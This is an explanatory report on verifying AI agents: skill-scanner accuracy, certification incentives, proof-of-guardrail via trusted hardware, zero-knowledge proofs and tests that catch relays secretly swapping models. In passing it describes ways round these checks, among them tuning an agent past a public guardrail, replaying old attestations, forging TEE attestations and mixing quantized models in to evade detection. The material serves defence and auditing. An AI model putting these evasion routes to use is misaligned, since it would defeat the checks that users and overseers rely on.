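Xiong and Zhang tested the scanners against the judgement of two people with experience in software security, who labelled 180 skills without seeing the scan results and then discussed their disagreements. The labellers flagged a skill if something about it deserved human review, whether or not it was malicious. Xiong and Zhang weighted the results to represent a pool of 276 skills whose files they had exactly as the marketplace was offering them. These skills had not changed since March, so they aren't typical of ClawHub as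 a whole.

| Scanner | Share of concerning skills it flagged | Share of harmless skills it passed | Share of its flags the reviewers agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 81% | 67% |
| Code patterns | 22% | 95% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 85% | 51% |

These rates imply that about 39% of the skills in the pool deserved a flag, meaning they had a problem that a human reviewer would want to discuss. Skills that had passed all three scanners were less likely to have such a problem, but 24% of them still did.

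A scanner's warnings can be wrong far more often than its passes when malicious products are rare. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills, of which 300 are malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 270 malicious skills and 4,985 honest ones, so about 95% of its warnings are false alarms. Of the 94,745 skills that pass, only 30 are malicious. A pass lowers the risk from 3 in 1,000 to about 3 in 10,000, which helps the buyer, but the developers of almost 5,000 honest skills get warnings on their listings.

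Holzbauer and colleagues found that ClawHub's scanners classed 46.8% of its skills as suspicious in early 2026, compared with 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. They then examined flagged skills alongside their source projects. A skill that deletes files, for example, looks less alarming inside a project for cleaning up disk space. Only 15 of 2,887 flagged combinations of a skill and a project (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The researchers treat their score as a guide for further review rather than proof that a skill is safe, because a project's documentation can explain a risky ability without ruling out its misuse.

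A marketplace could reduce false alarms by sending flagged skills to human reviewers. If each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing the 25,504 skills flagged as suspicious on ClawHub would take about 6,400 hours, or more than three years for one full-time employee. Developers also publish new versions every day. Marketplaces therefore have to choose which skills people review, and it is probably best to start with those that have the most users or the widest access. Xiong and Zhang found that the top tenth of skills received 47% of all downloads.

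### Limiting what a bad extension can do

These error rates matter less if an extension can do little harm. A skill that can read only one folder and has no internet access can't send a user's passwords to anyone, even if a reviewer failed to notice that it was designed to.

The expected loss from installing an extension is the chance that it is malicious times the damage it could do. Suppose one approved skill in 3,000 is malicious and full access to a computer would let it steal $30,000. The expected loss is $10. If permissions limit the possible theft to $300, it falls to 10 cents. To achieve the same reduction, reviewers would have to approve about 99% fewer malicious skills.

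Agents don't usually work this way by default. Liu and colleagues report that an installed skill typically has all of the user's privileges, with few requests for confirmation. Tools that restrict agents are beginning to appear. For example, NVIDIA's *NemoClaw for OpenClaw* runs OpenClaw assistants under rules about what they can do and how they handle data, but it was still an early preview.

Strict limits also interfere with legitimate skills. More than half of the readable skills in Xiong and Zhang's study appeared to run commands, and a similar share appeared to use the network. If the system asks for approval each time, a busy user may start approving everything. Permissions work best for extensions with a narrow purpose, because an unexpected request stands out.

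Access limits protect much less when data goes to a hosted agent, because they don't control what happens on the developer's server. If the financial-news assistant tailors its summaries to a user's investments, read-only access to her brokerage account stops it from placing a trade but doesn't stop the developer from selling a list of her holdings.

Sharing less is still worthwhile. If the assistant receives only the names of the companies she owns, and not the amounts, a leak reveals less. But many agents are useful because they have a lot of information about the user, so the safest setting may also remove the reason for using the agent.

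### Who pays the assessor?

A developer who wants a certificate usually chooses and pays the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. If a developer pays $5,000 a year and would otherwise stay for four more years, failing its agent costs the assessor $20,000 in fees. Passing a bad agent may cost the assessor nothing for years, particularly if users can't tell that the agent is bad.

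A certificate that is easy to get also attracts the wrong applicants. People already trust a well-known site, so it gains little from a seal, while a doubtful site may gain a lot. This fits the research discussed earlier, which suggests that labels add the most trust where people have some doubts. If the assessor rejects almost no applicants, doubtful sites can end up over-represented among seal holders.

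Edelman (2011) found this pattern in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*. He compared websites that held a paid seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known privacy certifier, with other popular sites. He judged them using SiteAdvisor, which tested sites for problems such as unwanted email and harmful downloads. About 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of those without it. The gap remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites. Sites with a Better Business Bureau seal, which was harder to get, were slightly more trustworthy than average, so the problem was weak checks rather than certification in general.

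*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) shows how incentives can change what auditors report, using a two-year field experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. Under this usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

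For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers made these changes together, so the trial can't show how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone.

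A marketplace could copy Gujarat's arrangement by collecting a fee from every developer, assigning assessors at random and paying a different team to repeat some of the tests. It would face two problems that Gujarat didn't. The law required the factories to be audited, but a developer can move to a marketplace that doesn't require audits. A second team also can't check whether a developer has kept a copy of a conversation the way it can measure what comes out of a chimney.

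Buyers could also pay for the testing. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit, buys the products it tests from ordinary shops, so manufacturers don't choose or pay the reviewer. This removes one conflict of interest, but somebody still has to fund tests of thousands of agents that may each have only a few hundred users.

### What existing certificates cover

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organization manages its AI. An auditor checks, for example, whether the company assesses risks, assigns responsibility, keeps records and corrects problems. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year. A company can meet this standard and still release a faulty agent. The certificate also covers only the organization that earned it, so the one Anthropic announced in January 2025 doesn't extend to a hobbyist whose agent runs on Anthropic's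 models.

AIUC-1, a standard that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) introduced in 2025, is closer to what a buyer of an agent wants to know. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society, and it combines a review of the certified company's procedures with tests of the agent. The certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests every quarter. AIUC also uses the standard to help insurers decide which agents to cover.

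Auditors quote a price for each job, so neither standard has a set price. Developers must prepare documents as well as pay the auditor, and as with other tests, the fixed costs are hardest on small developers. For example, $15,000 a year would come to 3 cents per user for an agent with 500,000 users and $30 per user for one with 500. It is unclear how many small developers hold either certificate, but the cost suggests that few do, and that the main customers will be firms whose business clients ask for one.

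A certificate for ordinary consumers is further away. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a workshop on a "Loyal Agent" mark for agents that act in their users' interest. Participants disagreed about whether a loyal agent need only avoid harming its user or must also promote the user's interests, and whether the mark should have several levels or be a simple pass. They also hadn't decided who would award it. Candidates included Consumer Reports, a new professional association, and a scheme like B Corp, which certifies companies for their social and environmental standards. The next steps included research on which marks work with consumers. The paper gives no price for the mark.

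Certifying an agent's loyalty to its user would be especially useful, because an accurate and secure agent can still steer the user toward whatever pays its developer most. Loyalty is also hard to test. An assessor could ask the financial-news assistant about a hundred companies and check whether it gives more favorable answers about those that pay its developer, but would need to know which companies those are.

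### Which agent, and until when?

Before relying on a certificate, a buyer needs to know what the assessor examined. "Certified" on the profile of the financial-news assistant could mean that an auditor checked the developer's paperwork, that the assistant passed a test, or that Loki, its fact-checker, passed one. A test of Loki alone wouldn't show that the assistant uses it. A useful certificate would name the agent, the model, the version of its instructions and tools, the tests, the results and the date.

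The number of tests matters too. If an agent passes 300 harmful-request tests without a failure, the rule of thumb from the previous section rules out a failure rate above about 1% on similar requests. That limit is useful for an agent that answers ten questions a day, but one that answers a million could still fail on thousands of them.

Drift can make a certificate out of date long before it expires. If a developer changes the agent every month, an annual certificate describes the running agent for about one month in twelve. Mittal proposes that certificates lapse with every change, which would keep them accurate but could require twelve assessments a year. Developers might then put off security fixes, as with discarded ratings.

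As a compromise, an assessor could repeat only the tests that a change might affect. Correcting a spelling mistake in the welcome message shouldn't require a new security audit, but switching to a cheaper model should. The assessor can detect a change to an extension by comparing fingerprints, but must rely on the developer to honestly report changes to a hosted agent.

### How outsiders can check the assessor

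A buyer who relies on a certificate has to trust the assessor rather than the developer. Mittal proposes that assessors act more like notaries than judges, so that others can check their work instead of having to accept their opinion. An assessor would publish which test it ran, a signed transcript of the results, and the random seed, a number that lets others select the same test questions. Anyone who doubted the results could then run the test again.

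Mittal would also put every certificate in a public log modeled on Certificate Transparency, a system set up after attackers broke into companies that vouch for websites' identities. Such a log calculates a fingerprint for every entry, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until a single one represents the whole log. Changing or deleting an old entry changes that final fingerprint, so anyone who saved an earlier one can detect the tampering. Checking that a certificate is in a log of a million entries takes only about 20 fingerprints.

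The log doesn't stop an assessor from lying, but it preserves the lie where others can find it. If an assessor invents a share f of its results and outsiders repeat k of its tests, chosen at random, the chance that they pick at least one invented result is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 10% of an assessor's certificates are false, repeating the tests behind 22 of them gives a 90% chance of finding at least one false certificate. An assessor with thousands of clients would be risking its whole business for a few extra fees, if somebody pays for the 22 tests and buyers hear about the result.

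A sceptic who retests an agent may get a different score even if the original assessor was honest. Suppose an agent answers 91% of questions correctly, and the assessor and the sceptic each test it on 500 different questions of the same kind. By chance alone, their scores will differ by more than about 3.5 percentage points one time in twenty. The developer may also have changed the agent between the two tests. Without a reliable record of which version each of them tested, a dishonest assessor can always blame the difference on an update.

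The log should also include failed tests. An agent with a 20% chance of passing a poorly designed test has about a 67% chance of passing at least once if its developer tries five assessors. A buyer who sees only the pass can't tell whether the other four failed the agent. Assessors could prevent this by recording each test in the log before running it, so that a missing result would be visible.

Mittal suggests two further checks. Users can compare an assessor's predictions with their own results and stop trusting one that is regularly too generous. An assessor can also put up a bond that it loses if a repeated test shows that it inflated a score. He accepts that a developer and an assessor can still profit for a while by colluding, and that nobody can tell from a log whether an assessor picks slightly easier tests for its clients.

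Mittal's proposal works best for abilities that outsiders can retest, such as summarizing contracts. For a claim like "we delete your conversations", an assessor can visit the developer, read the code and check the settings, but nobody can repeat those checks from a transcript. Mittal concedes that certificates for such claims depend on the assessor's authority. The user also has to trust that the same code is still running after the assessor leaves, unless the developer's hardware can prove it.

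## Can a developer prove that a safeguard ran without revealing the agent?

Some server hardware can attach to each answer a signed statement identifying the program that produced it. In March 2026, Jin and colleagues used such hardware to prove that a particular guardrail ran before a particular answer, while keeping the rest of the agent secret. They call this method proof-of-guardrail.

### Hashes, signatures and sealed computers

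A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns text of any length into 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash, so if two hashes match, the texts almost certainly do too. Nobody can work backward from a hash to the text either, so a developer can publish the hash of a secret prompt without revealing the prompt, as long as it is too long to guess.

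The signer creates a digital signature, like the one on an agent card, with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

A developer's own signature doesn't prove that a safeguard ran. The developer of the financial-news assistant could sign the statement "Loki checked this answer" even if Loki were switched off. For the signature to be evidence, someone else has to hold the private key and use it only to report what ran.

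A developer can prove that a safeguard ran without revealing the agent by using a trusted execution environment (TEE). This is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, so that even the machine's operator can't read its contents or alter them unnoticed. Phones use TEEs to protect fingerprint and face recognition, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". When a program starts in a TEE, the platform calculates the program's hash, called its measurement. The program can then request a hardware attestation, a statement containing this measurement and a short piece of data chosen by the program. The platform signs the statement with a key that the operator can't access, and anyone can trace the signature back to the platform's maker, such as Intel or Amazon.

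### How proof-of-guardrail works

The developer could run the whole assistant in a TEE and publish its measurement. But a measurement means something only to people who know which program it belongs to, so she would have to publish her prompt as well. Jin and colleagues avoid this by splitting the program in two. A public wrapper, f, contains the guardrail, g. The private agent, A, enters later as a secret input. For the financial-news assistant, the steps would be:

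1. The developer publishes the code of f, which includes Loki and its settings and passes the assistant's messages through it.
2. She starts f in a TEE on a rented server, and the platform records its measurement, m.
3. She loads the private assistant, A, into the running wrapper. This doesn't change m, because the platform has already taken the measurement.
4. A user asks a question, x. The wrapper runs the assistant, applies Loki and produces a response, r.
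5. The wrapper calculates a hash of the question and the response together, and the platform signs m and this hash.

The hash in the last step is

d = Hash(x, r)

The user receives the response and the attestation, and her software makes three checks. It traces the signature to the platform's published key, which rules out a forgery by the developer. It compares m with the measurement of the public wrapper, which anyone can calculate from the published code. Then it hashes her question and the response and compares the result with d. If all three checks succeed, the public wrapper produced this response to this question, and anyone who reads the wrapper's code can see that it applies Loki.

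The researchers built a working version around an OpenClaw assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The assistant could reach the model only through a relay inside the TEE, which intercepted every input, tool call and output to apply the guardrail. The relay held each answer until it was complete so the guardrail could check all of it.

Because m doesn't depend on the private agent, the developer can rewrite her prompt every day and the proof will still work. This also means users can't tell from a valid proof whether the agent has changed. The method also catches honest mistakes. If an update to the wrapper disconnects Loki, the measurement changes and users' checks fail.

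Loki is open-source, so a user could run it on a summary herself. The proof mainly saves her time and money. It is more useful when a guardrail checks steps she never sees, such as the agent's tool calls.

### Why the question has to be in the hash

Jin and colleagues allow a simpler version in which the hash covers only the response. Their Telegram demonstration uses this version, which leaves a gap.

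Suppose a user asks the financial-news assistant on Monday whether Company A's profit rose last quarter. It answers, "Yes, by 8%," and Loki finds this correct. On Tuesday, another user asks the same about Company B, whose profit fell. A dishonest developer could send her Monday's answer with Monday's attestation. The attestation would pass her check because the signature is genuine, the measurement is right, and the hash matches the answer she received. If the hash also covered the question, the check would fail because her question differs from Monday's.

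Including the question doesn't stop every such trick. If two users ask for Company A's latest results three months apart, the second could receive the first user's answer with a valid proof. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which describes a related system for language models, deals with old proofs by letting the requester supply a challenge that the signed statement must include. A user of the financial-news assistant could get the same protection by adding a random number to her question.

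A follow-up question such as "And the year before?" can't be understood without the earlier conversation, so a hash of only that question and its answer doesn't cover what the user was asking about. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system can include a hash of the whole chat session.

### What it costs to run

Jin and colleagues tested their implementation by tampering with it in three ways, one for each of the user's checks. They changed a line of the guardrail's code, altered a random byte of the attestation, and edited the response after the platform had signed it. The checks caught all 10 code changes, all 100 altered attestations, and all 100 edited responses. These tests show that the verification software works, but they didn't include attacks on the TEE itself.

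The table gives the average times in seconds. The researchers tested Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on the ToxicChat collection of chat messages. They tested Loki on a set of factual questions.

| Step | Ordinary server | TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a response, chat messages | 2.05 | 2.83 | 38% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 30% |
| Writing a response, factual questions | 1.93 | 2.41 | 25% |
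| Loki | 15.96 | 20.41 | 28% |

Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying one took 5 milliseconds. If the developer of the financial-news assistant already runs Loki on every answer, proving it would increase her users' wait from about 18 seconds to 23. Most of that time comes from the fact-checking.

The server also costs more. Jin and colleagues paid $0.192 an hour for a machine with a TEE, about 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that can run the same agent. The price is higher mainly because the TEE has to hold the whole guardrail program and its operating system in memory, which takes a larger machine.

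In dollars, the difference is modest. Over a 730-hour month, the server with the TEE costs about $140 and the ordinary one about $8, excluding fees for models and web searches. The extra $133 comes to $2.65 per user with 50 users, or less than 3 cents per user with 5,000, if one server can handle that many. A business could easily afford this, but a hobbyist who gives an agent away would get nothing back for it. As with the tests discussed earlier, honest developers will pay for the proof only if users' trust is worth more to them than it costs.

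### A checked answer can still be wrong

A valid proof shows that the guardrail ran, but the guardrail's verdict may still be wrong. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe cases, so the other 46% could have reached users with a valid proof attached. It was also wrong about 41% of the cases it flagged.

Loki did better at catching errors but raised many false alarms. It missed 19 in 100 false answers and flagged 39 in 100 true ones. Suppose the financial-news assistant drafts 1,000 answers, of which 100 are false. Loki catches 81 of the false ones and lets 19 through. It also flags 351 of the 900 true answers and passes the other 549. Of the 568 answers that pass, about 3.3% are false, compared with 10% of the drafts. In general, if a share q of the drafts is false, the share of false answers among those that pass is

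0.19q / (0.19q + 0.61(1 − q))

If 40% of the drafts were false, 17% of the answers that passed would be false. So the same proof can accompany a fairly reliable assistant or a poor one, depending on how many of its drafts are false. These error rates come from general factual questions, and Loki may do better or worse on company results.

The false alarms are also a problem for the developer, because a wrapper that blocked everything Loki flagged would block 432 of the 1,000 answers, most of them true. She might prefer a wrapper that runs Loki but only adds a warning, or one that ignores the verdict. All three versions would support the claim that Loki checked every answer. Each version has a different measurement, so an expert who reads the code can tell which one is running, but a user who sees only a badge for a valid proof can't.

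A hostile developer can also tune a private agent until its harmful answers get past a guardrail whose code is public. For these reasons, Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. It also doesn't keep a conversation private from the developer.

### Whom the user still has to trust

In the prototype, Amazon measures the wrapper and guards the signing key. Jin and colleagues see this as an advantage over an outside auditor because the developer already relies on Amazon to run the agent, so nobody has to trust an additional organization. Amazon also has little to gain from helping one small developer cheat and would risk a large business if caught.

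Users also depend on the hardware, and researchers keep finding ways around it. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack from ETH Zurich that let a malicious cloud host forge attestations on AMD machines. AMD has listed firmware updates for it. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged attestations on Intel machines with a small device attached to the server's memory. This second attack requires physical access to the server, which Intel and AMD say their technology isn't meant to withstand, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. A proof is therefore less trustworthy if the developer owns the machine than if she rents it from a large cloud company. Neither attack targeted the Amazon system that Jin and colleagues used.

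The wrapper's code may also be vulnerable because the private agent runs inside the same sealed space. An agent that can execute commands there might bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to text, such as prompts, that can't run as a program. This would suit the financial-news assistant but not an agent whose developer also wants to keep its software secret.

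Much of the work also happens outside the TEE. The prototype sent every model request, including those to Llama Guard, to an outside service. The attestation can show that the wrapper requested a verdict from Llama Guard, but not which model the service ran. The wrapper can at least confirm that it is connected to the genuine service. Loki similarly depends on the results of its web searches.

Someone also has to judge which guardrails work, because a developer could publish one that approves everything and still prove that it ran. Jin and colleagues expect researchers and other experts to agree on a recommended set by testing guardrails on shared benchmarks and trying to break them, because most users won't judge the code themselves. Whoever maintains that list will have much the same influence as a certifier, and will equally need to be independent of the developers.

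Users will also need software to check the proofs. In an example from the Telegram demonstration, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token. The bot advises against it and adds a line saying that the TEE has verified the response. Any bot can write that line, so it isn't evidence. The actual proof is a document of about 6,500 characters, which the user has to request with a special command and check with separate tools. Few people will do this, but verification is so quick that a messaging app could do it automatically for every answer.

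### Proving that a model passed a test

Hardware attestation can also support claims about tests. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for cases where the model's owner won't share the model and the auditor won't share the test questions, since an owner who has seen the questions could train the model to pass.

Each side checks an attestation that a TEE is running the agreed program, then encrypts its files and sends them to the TEE. The TEE runs the test and releases only the overall score. It also publishes, in a public log, an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. When a user later sends a question, another TEE loads the model, confirms that its hash matches the one in the log, and signs a statement linking the question, the answer and the score. If the owner has swapped the model since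 the test, the hashes differ and the TEE stops.

Unlike an ordinary certificate, this lets users check the score without taking the assessor's word for it, and tell whether the model that passed is the one answering them. But it doesn't make the test any better, and an auditor can still choose an easy one.

The prototype was slow. It ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on a TEE without a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs language models. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU, so a 100-token summary would take 54 seconds instead of half a second. The compressed model was also less accurate, answering 51.4% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version.

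Schnabl and colleagues paid $5.80 per 100,000 tokens to run the test in a trusted execution environment (TEE), $2.61 on a similar machine without one, and $0.12 on a GPU. The TEE therefore cost about 2.2 times as much as the similar machine and about 48 times as much as the GPU. They report a figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that compares the GPU to the machine without a TEE. They expect a version that uses GPUs with built-in TEE support to bring the overhead down to as little as 5 times.

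For small developers, the larger obstacle is that the model itself has to be in the TEE. A developer who uses GPT or Claude through an API doesn't have the model's files, so only the company that owns the model could arrange such an audit. It would cover the model but not the developer's prompt and tools. Proof-of-guardrail works with a model accessed through an API because only the wrapper has to be public and measured.

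### Proving where a model came from

Many developers publish a "model card", a short document that describes how they trained a model and how well it performs. Readers usually have to take its contents on trust. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) proposed backing the entries with hardware attestations. A TEE can sign a statement that a model with a certain hash was trained on a certain dataset, or reached a certain accuracy on a certain test, without revealing the model or the data.

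They also proposed "inference cards", which show that a particular model produced a particular output. This is probably the most useful part for agents. The contract-review agent described earlier could not tell that the agent it hired was running on a cheaper model, and an inference card would have revealed the model's hash.

A developer can also combine attestations. One might show that a model scored 91% on a test, and another that the same model wrote the answer on the user's screen. Neither shows that the test was good, so Duddu and colleagues propose that a trusted outside organization vouch for the test data. They also stress that an attestation guarantees that a computation took place, but not that it was correct. If a developer's privacy software has a bug, the TEE will still attest that the software ran.

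Their experiments used small models that classify census records, faces and film reviews. Attestation added at most about 2% to the time for training a model, testing it or describing its data. For a single prediction, it added between 40% and 3,955%, because the smallest model finishes in under a thousandth of a second and the hardware's signature takes almost 40 times as long. A cheaper option is for the hardware to vouch once for a signing key created inside the TEE, which then signs each prediction. By the paper's timings, this reduces the extra time to between 17% and 117%. (The percentages printed beside those timings are a hundred times smaller, apparently by mistake.)

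Chantasantitam and colleagues extended this approach to language models, using an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU that both support TEEs. Hashing the model is the slow part, taking about 27 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B, so a single answer with proof took 43 seconds instead of 15. The system hashes the model only once per session, so a session of 50 questions took 256 seconds instead of 227. Across three models, the proof took 46% to 66% of the total time for a single answer, but only 4% to 11% for a session. The runs without the proof also used a TEE, so these figures exclude any time the TEE itself adds.

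### Proof by mathematics alone

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a hardware maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties her to one set of secret weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. She can then prove that a model with those weights gives a particular answer to a particular question, without revealing the weights.

These proofs typically turn each step of the calculation into a claim about polynomials, which a verifier can test at a random point instead of repeating the calculation. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can have the same value at no more than 1,000 points. If the verifier picks a point at random from a trillion, a false claim has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of passing. Additional cryptography hides the secret values during the test.

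Checking such a proof takes little computing, but producing one takes a lot. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a well-known system, took 388 seconds to produce a proof for Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023. The proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.4 seconds to verify. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can require its own proof. *DiFR* (2025) reports a proving time of 803 seconds per token for a model almost twice as large. At that rate, a 100-token summary of a company's results would take about 22 hours to prove, and a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

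Newer methods are faster but prove something different or give up some secrecy. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers how a model was trained rather than what it answers. It took between 16 and 131 seconds to produce a proof for a 512-token challenge, on models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by the model's layers so that many computers can work on it at once, but it reports proof sizes only for small models. The lightweight method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes a few milliseconds to commit to a calculation and 12 milliseconds to verify it. However, the proof includes some of the model's weights, which a company with a secret model may not accept.

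Even a fast zero-knowledge proof would have the same basic limits as a hardware attestation. It could show that a guardrail model ran on an answer, but not that the guardrail's verdict was right. A developer who rents a model would also still need the model's owner to produce any proof about it.

### Which method suits a small developer?

The table compares the methods by what they prove and how far they have come.

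| Method | What it proves | What stays secret | Reported cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-guardrail, Jin and colleagues | A public guardrail ran before this answer | The prompt and the rest of the agent | Responses 25–38% slower, server 18.5 times the price | Working demonstration on Telegram |
| Attestable audit, Schnabl and colleagues | The model that wrote this answer got a certain score on a certain test | The model and the test questions | About 2.2 times the cost without a TEE, about 48 times that of a GPU | Prototype with a small language model |
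| Property cards, Duddu and colleagues | How a model was trained and tested, or which model made a prediction | The model and its training data | Up to about 2% for training and tests, at least 40% for one prediction with a hardware signature | Prototype with small classifiers |
| Property cards, Chantasantitam and colleagues | The same for language models, including whole chat sessions | The model and its training data | 4–11% of the time for a session, 46–66% for one answer | Prototype on commercial hardware |
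| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | A model with certain secret weights produced this answer | The model | Several minutes or more per token | Research |

Proof-of-guardrail is the only one of these that a developer building on a rented model can adopt alone. She can use the others if the model's provider supplies the proofs, or if she runs an open model on a server she rents.

Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure already rent out the hardware these proofs rely on, GPUs with TEE support, and Chantasantitam and colleagues note that AI companies are exploring TEEs for running their models. Meta uses them in Private Processing, a system for WhatsApp. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* lists this system among those affected by a weakness that could let an attacker redirect a user's connection from a genuine TEE to a compromised machine. The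 weakness would matter more for privacy than for a guardrail proof, because the proof's signed hash covers the response itself, whichever machine delivers it. Jin and colleagues have published the code for their Telegram bot, so other developers can build on it, but it is unclear whether anyone yet offers such proofs to ordinary users.

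## How can outsiders detect a false safety claim?

Hardware proofs only help if the developer sets them up, and a dishonest developer has no reason to. Without them, outsiders can judge a hosted agent only by its answers. Those answers can expose some false claims about models, guardrails and abilities, but they reveal very little about what happens to a user's data.

### Comparing an agent with the model it claims to use

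Asking an agent which model it runs on doesn't work well. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models this question hundreds of times each. The models named at most their family and maker, and when asked directly about their size, they answered reliably less than 5% of the time. A one-line hidden instruction to pose as Meta's Llama usually misled the tester.

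Testers therefore compare behaviour. Language models have habits, even in trivial choices. Suppose a tester asks the genuine model 100 times to pick a number from 1 to 10, and it picks 7 in 60 of them. The suspect service picks 7 in only 30. If both were the same model, the best estimate for each would be 45. The chi-squared statistic adds up how far the counts are from that estimate:

χ² = sum of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

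Here it comes to about 18.2. Two samples from the same model would differ this much only about once in 50,000 comparisons.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, built a test from five such questions. They stored 1,000 answers per question from the genuine model, asked the suspect model each question 50 times, and combined the five results so that one revealing question could outweigh four uninformative ones. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the stored answers cost at most another $0.96 per model.

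Another test uses factual questions near the limit of what a model can answer reliably. Most models can name the capital of France, and none can reliably give the population of a tiny village. Some questions fall between these extremes, and one model answers them the same way every time, sometimes with the same wrong number, while others answer differently. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the genuine model's answers differ from its own earlier ones, then checks whether the suspect model's answers differ significantly more often. The test caught all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons with the genuine model. An audit of GPT-6 Astra, an expensive model, cost about $0.67.

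Both tests improve on an older method that compares ordinary passages of text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, had each service continue snippets from Wikipedia and counted how many words or word fragments matched, position by position. The distance between the genuine model and the suspect is

(average match within the genuine answers) + (average match within the suspect's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two sets)

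If the suspect runs the genuine model, its answers resemble the genuine model's answers as much as the genuine answers resemble each other, so the distance between the two sets is close to zero.

### How often services sell the wrong model

Most audits have examined services that sell access to other companies' models. A relay, for example, passes a customer's request to a model and returns the answer, often for less than the official price. Small developers are among the likely customers, and if a relay uses a different model from the one it advertises, they may name the wrong model in good faith.

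| Study | What the researchers tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, summer 2024 | 31 versions of four Llama models, from nine providers | 11 (35%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, late 2025 | 24 models from three unofficial resellers | 11 (46%) |
| Fang and colleagues, 2026 | 28 models on six platforms | 7 (25%) |
| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both | 9 (45%) |

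None of the researchers drew a random sample, so these shares aren't estimates for the whole market. A flag means that the answers differ from the genuine model's, but it doesn't prove fraud, because the provider may have compressed the model to save memory or changed its settings.

In the newest study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, this difference could be chance (p = 0.07). In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that price didn't predict how much accuracy a customer lost, so paying more is poor protection.

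Zhang and colleagues also found that a model can pass an identity check and still perform much worse through a reseller than through the official service. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed their check at all three resellers, but it scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions there, compared with about 84% through Google's own service. They suspect that the resellers had switched off or cut the model's reasoning to save money.

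Wu and colleagues checked token counts and tool calls as well as answers. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. The relays may have added hidden text to the requests or miscounted the tokens. Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools, which could be dangerous for an agent that carries out every call it receives.

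### Where text comparison fails

Cai and colleagues tested the main detection methods against a provider who is trying not to get caught. The hardest case was quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Programs trained to tell a model's writing from that of its quantized copy did no better than chance. Test scores barely changed either, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2% on a general-knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% when quantized.

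Substitution is even harder to detect when a provider mixes answers from the advertised model with answers from an altered copy. When a quantized copy produced 20% of the answers, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the provider about as rarely as it would flag an honest one. Checking for exact matches instead flagged honest providers, because even their services never reproduced the researchers' own model output word for word.

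The probabilities that a model assigns to each word gave the strongest signal. But providers can refuse to supply these probabilities, and a tester needs a copy of the genuine model for comparison, which rules out closed models. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method works reliably in every setting against a provider determined to cheat, and they considered trusted hardware more promising.

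Newer tests are better at detecting services that send only some of their requests to a substitute model. In simulations, Fang and colleagues' method caught 95% of services that sent just 15% of requests to a substitute. However, their main experiments substituted different models, which are easier to detect than a quantized copy of the original.

### Testing a whole agent

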